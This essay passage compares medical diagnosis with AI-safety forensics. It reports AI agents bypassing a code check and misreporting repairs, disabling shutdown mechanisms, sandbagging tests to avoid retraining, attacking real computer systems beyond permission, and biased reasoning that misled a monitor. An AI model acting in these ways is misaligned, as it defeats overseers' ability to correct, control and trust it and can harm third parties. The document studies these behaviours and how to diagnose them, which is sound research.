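This gap between recognition and attack also matters when researchers look inside an agent. Like finding IgE, finding that a network represents "everything on the table" as a category shows that the agent could act on that category, but not that it does. The closest counterpart to the food challenge is a test like the moved coin, in which the agent encounters the suspected target and can act on it. Engineers have the advantage of being able to run this test in a simulated kitchen, where nobody gets hurt.

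### Measuring the size of the response

Doctors who suspect a cytokine storm often measure ferritin, an iron-storing protein that rises steeply in severe inflammation. The HScore combines ferritin with eight other findings, including fever, blood counts and an enlarged liver or spleen, to estimate the probability of HLH.

Knaak, Nyvlt and colleagues (2020), in *Hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis in critically ill patients*, calculated the score for 2,623 intensive-care patients in Berlin who had raised ferritin. Forty of them had HLH. A cut-off of 168 points identified all 40 and correctly ruled out HLH in 94.1 per cent of the rest. But the other 5.9 per cent amounted to about 152 patients, so roughly four out of five high scores were false alarms.

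| Test and group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC count for SCID, all newborns | 96% of known cases | 99.98% | 50 of 562 (9%) |
| Oxidative burst, children with suspicious symptoms | 100% | 90% | 38 of 41 (93%) |
| HScore of at least 168, intensive care | 100% | 94.1% | About 40 of 192 (21%) |
| Ferritin of at least 9,083 μg/L, intensive care | 92.5% | 91.9% | About 37 of 246 (15%) |

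Although the burst test has the lowest specificity in the table, its positive results are the most trustworthy because more than half of the children who took it had the disease. By the same arithmetic, if one agent run in a thousand involves a misdirected goal, a test as accurate as the HScore will wrongly flag about 59 runs for every one it flags correctly.

The HScore's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the experts who confirmed the 40 cases in Berlin used the HScore as one of their criteria and didn't review patients whom no doctor had suspected of having HLH.

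Shiga, Nozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of HScore for macrophage activation syndrome complicating Still's disease*, found a similar problem in a different group. Still's disease causes high fevers and arthritis, and sometimes leads to a form of HLH. The best cut-off for these patients was 192, partly because a quarter of those without the complication scored 168 or more. At 192, the score had a sensitivity of 96.0 per cent and a specificity of 96.7 per cent. But one item in the score is a bone-marrow finding that the experts had also used to decide who had the complication. Without that item, sensitivity fell to 92.0 per cent and specificity to 83.6 per cent.

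Ferritin and the HScore show that inflammation is severe, but not whether the cause is a feedback loop with high gain, an oversized trigger or a weak brake. Engineers can test for high gain directly by disturbing a copy of an agent's run and checking whether the disturbance grows. Doctors can't do this because they can't copy a patient.

### What a remedy reveals

When a treatment works, it is tempting to conclude that it corrected the cause. How much the improvement proves depends on how often the same treatment would have helped if the cause had been something else:

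odds of A over B after improvement = odds before × P(improvement | A) / P(improvement | B)

Suppose two causes seem equally likely, and a drug helps 80 per cent of patients with cause A and 10 per cent of those with cause B. If the patient improves, A becomes eight times as likely as B. If the drug instead helped 90 per cent of patients with either cause, the two causes would remain equally likely after an improvement.

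Steroids are close to that second case. Rae and colleagues gave the steroid prednisolone to seven patients whose immune systems were attacking their blood cells. The patients had defects in six different genes. All seven improved at first, but they all needed further treatment because the attack returned or persisted as the dose came down. A doctor who saw only the first few weeks would have learned almost nothing about the underlying fault, and the drug would have suppressed symptoms that might have helped identify it.

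Replacement immunoglobulin is more informative. Donated antibodies stopped the infections of Bruton's patient, which was good evidence that he had been falling ill for lack of antibodies. The response couldn't show why he lacked them, since the same treatment helps people with many different antibody deficiencies. A response to immunoglobulin doesn't always mean that antibodies were missing, because large doses are also used to restrain immune attacks, as Rae and colleagues did for one patient whose blood cells were under attack.

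Allergen immunotherapy is informative because it is specific to the allergen used. If grass-pollen injections relieve a patient's June symptoms but not the sneezing that cats cause all year, the June symptoms were probably a response to grass. But the treatment takes years, and allergies can change on their own in that time, so one patient's improvement is weaker evidence than a comparison with untreated patients.

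Emily Whitehead improved so quickly after the interleukin-6 blocker that it was probably not a coincidence. But her recovery isn't evidence that interleukin-6 started the cytokine storm, and in her case doctors knew that the engineered T cells had started it.

CTLA-4 deficiency shows that a remedy may not match the kind of failure a patient seems to have. The patient's T cells attack healthy organs, which looks like a targeting problem, but the treatment, abatacept, supplies a missing brake on those cells. Abatacept is a manufactured protein that contains the outer portion of CTLA-4 and does part of its job. If it calms the attack, that supports the diagnosis but can't prove it, because abatacept also helps many people with rheumatoid arthritis whose CTLA-4 genes are normal. Counting regulatory T cells wouldn't settle the question either. Rae and colleagues point out that patients with this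 deficiency can have a raised percentage of regulatory T cells that work poorly.

A remedy is most convincing when it corrects two problems that seem unrelated. Rae and colleagues cite early reports that ruxolitinib, a drug that reduces signalling through STAT1, helped with both the yeast infections and the autoimmune disease that an overactive STAT1 gene can cause. An ordinary immunosuppressant would probably calm the autoimmune disease but make the infections worse.

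A treatment can also work without correcting the original fault. Leiding and colleagues describe a 1991 trial in which injections of interferon-gamma reduced serious infections among 128 people with chronic granulomatous disease. Later studies found that the drug had not restored the faulty enzyme in most patients, although it had done so in some cells in the laboratory. How it works is still unclear.

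For agents, the equivalent of a steroid is any restriction that reduces harm whatever its source. If the family with the clean plates and the family with the stoneware both require a person to approve each of their robot's movements, both kitchens will have fewer accidents, but nobody will learn that one robot has the wrong goal and the other over-corrects. Halving the size of each correction is a better diagnostic test because it should save the stoneware but leave the other robot loading clean plates.

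### Finding out what a model can do

Capability elicitation means measuring what a model can do with better prompts, tools or further training. It is the nearest counterpart to stimulating neutrophils in a laboratory. A model's first attempt at a task may reveal little about its skill, just as resting neutrophils reveal little about whether they could kill a microbe.

Testing a model only under unfavorable conditions can underestimate its capability. Babu and Shukla's agents nearly always succeeded once they had the correct goal, and the models that Nam and colleagues tested did much worse when the conversation already contained wrong answers.

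Success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. If a model solves a new problem and couldn't have copied the answer, it has the ability to solve it, at least under those conditions. If it fails, the tester may have been unlucky. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has about a 21 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). More attempts reduce this risk, but they don't help if the prompt is unclear or the model lacks a tool it knows how to use. The best score testers obtain is a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a better method may later raise it.

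Further training is the strongest form of elicitation, but it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Suppose that training on 20 pictures of glass plates raises the robot's success with glass from zero to 90 per cent. To find out whether the robot already had the skill, engineers could train a similar network that has never seen glass on the same 20 pictures. If that network reaches only 10 per cent, the robot probably had most of the skill already. If it also reaches 90 per cent, the robot learned the skill from the pictures, and its original failure was a lack of ability.

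Elicitation can also make an agent look more capable than it is in ordinary use. A strong stimulant can produce a normal burst from neutrophils that fail against real microbes. A robot might find glass plates when an engineer lights them from behind and describes their edges, but still miss them at dinner. Capability failure concerns what an agent can do in the situation it is in, so engineers need an ordinary test as well as an assisted one. If the robot succeeds only with help, the help that worked is a clue to what it lacks.

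### When the agent recognizes the test

Cells can behave differently in a laboratory and in the body, which is why tests on human blood missed the danger of TGN1412. Immunologists can find such errors by changing the test conditions, because a patient's cells can't recognise a test or adjust their behaviour to affect the diagnosis.

Developers and independent researchers have found that leading AI models, unlike immune systems, can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. In experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed when they had information suggesting that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. These experiments don't establish how often models do this when nobody has set up a reason for it.

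This is a more serious problem than an inaccurate test because it can put an agent in the wrong category. An agent that fails on purpose, against its designers' wishes, appears to have a capability failure, but its low score results from a misdirected goal, which the test was supposed to rule out. Nothing comparable happens in agammaglobulinaemia, where the patient's B cells can't conceal an ability to make antibodies.

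Agents may also recognize the target tests and behave differently in them. A robot that recognizes the mock kitchen might leave clean plates alone there but load them in a family's home. Repeating the test would help little, because the robot could recognize it every time. A second stimulant in the burst test provides partly independent evidence, but ten evaluations that a model recognizes for the same reason may provide little more evidence than one.

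A model can pretend to lack a skill much more easily than it can pretend to have one, so a high score is good evidence of ability, unless the model has cheated. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a good goal, so evidence from real use is valuable. Further training on correct answers also helps, because a model that already has a skill should recover it quickly. But a quick recovery doesn't prove that the model was hiding the skill, since a poor prompt could have caused the low score, and some models just learn fast.

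### Does an agent have parts to test?

An immunologist can draw blood, separate the neutrophils and test them on their own. Engineers can test parts of some agents the same way. They can point the household robot's camera at a test card, or put a plate directly into its gripper. If the camera can't find the edge of a glass plate when nothing else is happening, they have located the fault without considering the robot's goals.

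A single neural network has no such part to remove. Engineers can show it photographs and ask which plates are clean, but this tests the whole network on a smaller task. The network might answer correctly and still load clean plates because it doesn't use that information when choosing its movements. It might also answer wrongly but load the right plates, if it can use information about plates to choose movements but not to answer in words.

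The contrast with medicine is one of degree, because even a test on cells in a tube doesn't isolate a part completely. The burst test depends on two enzymes, although it seems to examine only one, and immunologists discovered this only by comparing it with a test that bypassed the second enzyme. Engineers need a way to change one step in a network's processing while leaving the others nearly as they were. If they can do that, they can test the step much as they would test a camera. If every such change also disturbs the network's other abilities and goals, the result describes the altered network and may not apply to the one that failed.

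## How do investigators establish why a language-model agent misbehaved?

If a language-model agent deletes the program that monitors it, the deletion could be a blunder or an attempt to escape oversight. Engineers can investigate why the agent did it by changing what the neural network reads, though they can't yet isolate one step of its computation and test it alone. They can restore the files, alter one sentence of the instructions and run the agent again from the same point, and they can repeat this hundreds of times.

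### Mistake or misalignment

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, developed a procedure for investigating why an agent misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay about the same work, calls this procedure model forensics. The essay classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew that the action went against the user's intention and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused the harm without realizing it.

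The right remedy depends on why the agent misbehaved. If it deleted the monitor while trying to make a slow program faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. An agent that meant to escape monitoring will look for a way round the filter, so its developers will need stronger and more expensive defences.

Under these definitions, both mistakes and misalignment can arise from either capability failure or goal misdirection. The robot that loads clean plates doesn't know that the family wants them left on the table, so it is making a mistake, even though it pursues the wrong goal skilfully. The essay attributes mistakes to a lack of capability, which is too narrow, since a more capable version of this robot would still clear the table, only faster. A capability failure can also lead to misalignment, as when an agent can't repair a program and reports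 that it has, knowing this is false.

Words like "knew" and "wanted" need care here. The essay treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does in many situations. A model can have a motivation in this sense without having feelings or even a single consistent point of view.

The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, testers planted false and damaging material about Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4.5, in the model's web search results, and the model invented its own results. This looked like deception to protect the company, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted material for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show what proportion of alarming actions are innocent, but they do show that an action alone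 is poor evidence of its motive.

In model forensics, investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a task, and form hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then test each hypothesis by changing the instructions or the surroundings in ways that should alter the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. The chain of thought doesn't always reflect the real causes, so Singh and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses to test.

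Researchers practised these investigations on six simulated tasks in which models behave in worrying ways. Nobody knows the models' true motives in these tasks, so the researchers checked whether independent experiments agreed. Anthropic has proposed the related standard of judging an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of changing the prompt.

### Kimi and the type errors

In one task, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its changes. The check looks for type errors, places where the code uses one kind of data where another belongs, such as text in place of a number. It blocks saving while any errors remain. The library already contained a great many, so the check blocked Kimi's own changes. Kimi could either fix every error or disobey its instructions and find a way to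 save without fixing them. It used a workaround in 13 per cent of runs.

Kimi's chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. If laziness was the cause, Kimi should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly as the number decreased.

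Another possible explanation was that Kimi thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked what somebody else should do in the same situation, but it never did.

The smooth decline is weaker evidence of reluctance than it looks, because a model that loses track during long repairs would also give up more often when there were more errors to fix. But Kimi fixed every error in some runs, so it wasn't simply unable to do the job. Reluctance is the better explanation, though having more errors to fix may also make the job harder for Kimi.

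The researchers still had to find out whether Kimi knew it was going against the user's wishes when it took the shortcut. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly.

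How much this counts depends on how likely the test was to expose a model that did know. Suppose it seems equally likely before the test that the model knew or didn't know, and that a model that didn't know would never show signs of concealment.

| Chance that the test exposes a knowing model | Probability that Kimi knew, after no sign of concealment |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 41% |

There are several reasons to think the chance was low. Kimi may have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. The definition of misalignment also doesn't include concealment. People often break rules knowingly and openly, and a model might do the same.

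*If we had a misalignment warning shot* therefore concludes only that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment. The essay suggests creating pairs of models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake, to see whether investigators can tell them apart. These pairs would serve as a positive control. If the review test exposed most of the models that acted knowingly, Kimi's result would be much more reassuring.

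### Do models resist being shut down?

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after being warned that a shutdown might come and that it should allow it. Palisade eventually ran more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Many readers wondered whether models were developing a drive to survive.

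Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports on a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect all the problems before submitting its answers, so a shutdown prevented it from finishing. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Looking through its files first or trying to submit its answers early counted as failure. This standard was stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as failure, so the 7 per cent compliance rate in the table doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs.

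| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The last three rows were also 100 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear to them which took priority. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when the researchers threatened to wipe and replace it.

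The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival drive in this setting, with two qualifications. First, the clearest instructions also told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes issued no command at all, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Some of the failures in the 84 per cent row were therefore attempts to cooperate, and the improvement to 100 per cent doesn't come only from clearer priorities. Second, Gemini may not have treated the threat as real. In 89 per cent of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its chain of thought included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

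Palisade replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to finish the task. But it had found that some models still resisted after being told that the shutdown instruction took precedence. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wordings in its own version of the test, they worked less well than DeepMind's.

Palisade also argued more generally that, with so many possible prompts, someone who searches hard enough can probably find one that removes almost any behaviour, or one that produces it. It therefore matters how hard each side searched. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

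A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought that the argument about survival missed the danger. An agent can't finish most tasks if somebody switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. On this view, Gemini may have followed that reasoning and then given more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can write such an instruction for shutdown, but they can't list every harmful action that might help an agent with its task.

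One of the investigators accepted that the models were avoiding shutdown to complete their task, and called this narrow instrumental convergence. This seemed manageable to the investigator if developers can set an agent's priorities in plain language at the start of each session. The investigator would worry more about a general tendency to avoid shutdown, acquired in training, that persists whatever the instructions. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that works out in every session that it should stay switched on is about as dangerous as one that acquired the tendency in training.

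Another commenter doubted that the instructions were so ambiguous. A student who is told to take a quiz, and to let go of the pen if someone comes to take it, doesn't hide the pen. The reply was that Gemini seemed to treat the situation more like an escape room. If a voice there announces that taking the key will end the game, a player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get around the announcement.

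The pen example is persuasive for the trials in which the model was warned in advance. The designers' intention was clear enough in those trials, so a model that resisted in order to finish its mathematics was competently pursuing a different goal. This is a mild form of goal misdirection, even if it began with a misunderstanding. In the trials without a warning, nobody had told the model which instruction took priority, so its behaviour is hard to classify, as with the clean plate that had stood on a dusty shelf.

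### Did o3 underperform on purpose?

The model forensics researchers later overreached with a similar argument. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a test in which a model about to answer arithmetic questions learns from a document that if it scores above 50 per cent, its developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, which could answer nearly every question correctly, scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. This sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, looked like self-protection.

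R1's chain of thought suggested otherwise. The model's instructions began by saying that the testers wanted to determine whether they could deploy it. R1 often combined this with the document and concluded that the testers wanted a low score. The researchers removed the opening sentence, lengthened the document, and moved the passage about consequences to a log of old changes, with a note that the policy still applied. The sandbagging rate fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent for R1, and from 31.6 per cent to zero for o3. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions fully explained the sandbagging in both models.

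A researcher who co-wrote *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, objected that a merely confused model's performance shouldn't depend so much on the consequence of a high score. The study had varied that consequence, and o3 did badly when a high score would stop its deployment or make it lose knowledge, but not when the consequence was something else.

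The investigators answered that changing the consequence also changed how confusing the prompt was. The prompt began by talking about deployment, so only a consequence that concerned deployment would conflict with it. The objector then tested prompts without this opening, running each combination 200 times. In many of them, o3 still did significantly worse when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, and in none did it do significantly worse for the control consequences. The investigators accepted that these results answered their point. They also said that they regretted the wording of their conclusion, and that they had only tried on o3 what they had developed for R1.

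The dispute is about o3, and the explanation for R1 still looks sound. The objector claims only that the consequences explain some of o3's sandbagging, so confusion could explain the rest.

Clarifying the instructions could mislead an investigator. Suppose one model does badly on a test only because it misunderstands the testers, while another does badly only when it has both a reason to avoid a high score and unclear instructions to use as an excuse. Clearer instructions would improve both models' scores, so the improvement alone would not show whether a model had misunderstood the test or done badly on purpose.

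| Instructions | Effect of a high score on the model | Confused model does badly | Model with a motive and an excuse does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Retraining | 30% | 30% |
| Clear | Retraining | 0% | 0% |
| Unclear | None | 30% | 0% |

Clear instructions stop the misbehavior in both models, so investigators can't use them to tell which model they have. Steroids are a poor diagnostic test for the same reason, since patients with different diseases can improve on them. Investigators can distinguish the two models by removing the consequence while leaving the instructions equally unclear.

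### Changing twelve things at once

An investigator who edits one prompt after another may stop at the first edit that gives a satisfying answer. Choosing the changes in advance and making them at random reduces this risk. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes such a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers built 11 simulated environments, each with 12 features that they could switch independently, and ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models. They measured how each feature affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that broke norms or went against what people intended.

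They called six of the features strategic because these should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. These included a conflict between the agent's goals and its operators', a threat to its continued operation, and human monitoring. The other six, the non-strategic features, included the date in the scenario and an instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

On average, each group explained about half of the changes in behaviour, and the strategic share was between roughly 30 and 70 per cent for many of the models. The strongest strategic features were a goal conflict and an explicit goal in the instructions. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, or 40 per cent to 50 per cent.

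Such behaviour became more common when the agent had more to gain, which is fairly strong evidence that it is not always random confusion. The percentages describe how much the behaviour changed when the researchers switched these particular features, so they don't show that half of the bad actions were misaligned. UK AISI acknowledges that another choice of features could have produced a different split. The reason for an effect can also be unclear. For example, a conflict of goals might give an agent a motive to delete a message, or just draw its attention to the possibility.

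### Forgotten, missing or disregarded

Suppose a family tells its household robot in the morning that a blue bowl will crack in the dishwasher. If the robot loads the bowl that evening, it may have lost track of the warning during a long day's work. In another house, the only warning is printed under the bowl, and the robot loads the bowl without looking there. In a third, the robot has the warning in full view and loads the bowl anyway because that is quicker.

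A response to the paper on error-incoherence by Hägele and colleagues proposes a way to separate these cases in language-model agents. Investigators would replay a failure and repeat the important information just before the harmful decision. If the agent now acts well, it had probably lost track of the information. If the agent never had the information, investigators would give it an easy way to look or ask before acting. If it does so and then avoids the harm, its original mistake was failing to check. The proposal treats any failure that persists after both changes as a problem with the agent's values.

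The response predicts that lost information causes most failures, especially in long runs. Neither this prediction nor the proposed three-way test has been evaluated empirically.

The test would also need a control, because a warning repeated at the last moment restores the information but also adds emphasis, and may suggest that somebody is watching. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions an experiment with this ambiguity, in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve another model's performance in mathematics. It often cheated by copying the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, but stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the cheating to poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to comment on the risk every turn. Asking it to write about an unrelated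 risk would show whether any regular interruption has the same effect.

Deciding on "wrong values" by elimination is riskier still. An agent may ignore a warning because it doesn't understand it or doesn't believe it.

### When a model attacks a real target

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, which would have made the attacks mistakes.

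In September, after a longer investigation, the company revised this judgement. It found that the models had shown biased reasoning, tending to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless, continuing with the task even when this could do harm. It also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. The three incidents it examined in depth were quite different from one another.

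| Model | What it stated about the target | Effect of further information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Little, until the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | It was part of a copy of the internet, and later that it was real | It stopped on realizing this, but in most repeat runs it carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that belonged to the exercise | Signs that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue |

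Opus 4.7's conduct comes closest to a failure caused by missing information. Anthropic still called it reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption that it was allowed to attack a real company.

Mythos 5 is the most worrying of the three and the hardest to fit into the forensic definitions. It didn't openly acknowledge a violation and carry on, but if the task had biased its reading of the evidence, its stated belief wasn't an honest mistake either. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests some awareness of the problem, though Anthropic found its answers inconsistent.

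Mythos 5 also attacked real people during separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated continuations of the worst run. When they added about four facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 such facts, it still continued the attack in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

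These results are the closest thing to a test of restoring information, and they count against the prediction that this will resolve most failures, at least for this model and this kind of task. They don't show that wrong values alone explain the remaining failures. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. But they had little information about the model's training, and they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

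Biased reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on a chain of thought. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as not real.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat investigations like these because they would need a complete record of what the agent read and did, a copy of its files, and a way to imitate any websites that have since changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and interview staff. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

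### Incidents that users report

Most users who see an agent misbehave have only a record of the conversation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such records. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They identified 698 incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, from more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. When the evidence was unclear, they assumed an ordinary error.

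That default is sensible for a public count, because it is easy to make a false accusation from a screenshot. But a model that always left room for an innocent explanation would seldom be counted. The total of 698 incidents also overstates the number of scheming cases, because it includes "related behaviour" such as disobedience without concealment.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. People may also have been giving agents more work and more freedom, which would produce more incidents even if the models hadn't changed. A transcript can show that an agent ignored an instruction and then lied about it, which is useful evidence that this happens outside laboratories. To find out why, investigators would have to run the agent again under different conditions.

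### What a food challenge doesn't have to ask

Re-running an agent with one thing changed is much like a food challenge. The researchers varied the number of type errors much as a doctor varies the dose of peanut. In both cases, a response that grows with the amount suggests that the factor being varied contributes to it.

But doctors can treat the child's peanut allergy without asking whether the mast cells knew that the peanut was harmless. Developers can also make some repairs to an agent without deciding what it knew. For example, they can tell an agent like Opus 4.7 exactly which systems it may attack. They do have to consider what the agent knew if it might work around the repair, since an agent that understands what a filter is for can look for actions that the filter doesn't cover.

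Mythos 5 could recognize, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person, but this had little effect on what it did. The nearest immune comparison is perhaps a child who is sensitized to peanut but can eat it safely, since in both cases recognition doesn't determine the response. But an antibody recognizes a molecule only by binding to it. It has no information about whether an attack is permitted, and it can't disregard a prohibition.

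People with hay fever know that pollen is harmless, but they sneeze anyway because this knowledge has no influence on their mast cells. A language model answers questions and chooses actions with the same network, so it is more surprising that its answers and actions often disagree. In another experiment by the group behind model forensics, Kimi K2 Thinking could win a guessing game by reading a file that contained the answer. When the researchers asked Kimi about a run in which it had just done this, it called the move legitimate 80 per cent of the time, but it never did so when it reviewed the same record as an outside observer.

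*If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a network drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. In that case, there may be no single answer to whether Kimi knew that it was cheating. An investigator who finds this should report both the model's answers to questions and which changes altered its behaviour, without forcing these findings into a verdict of misalignment or mistake. Developers can act on what altered the behaviour even if the model's answers remain puzzling.
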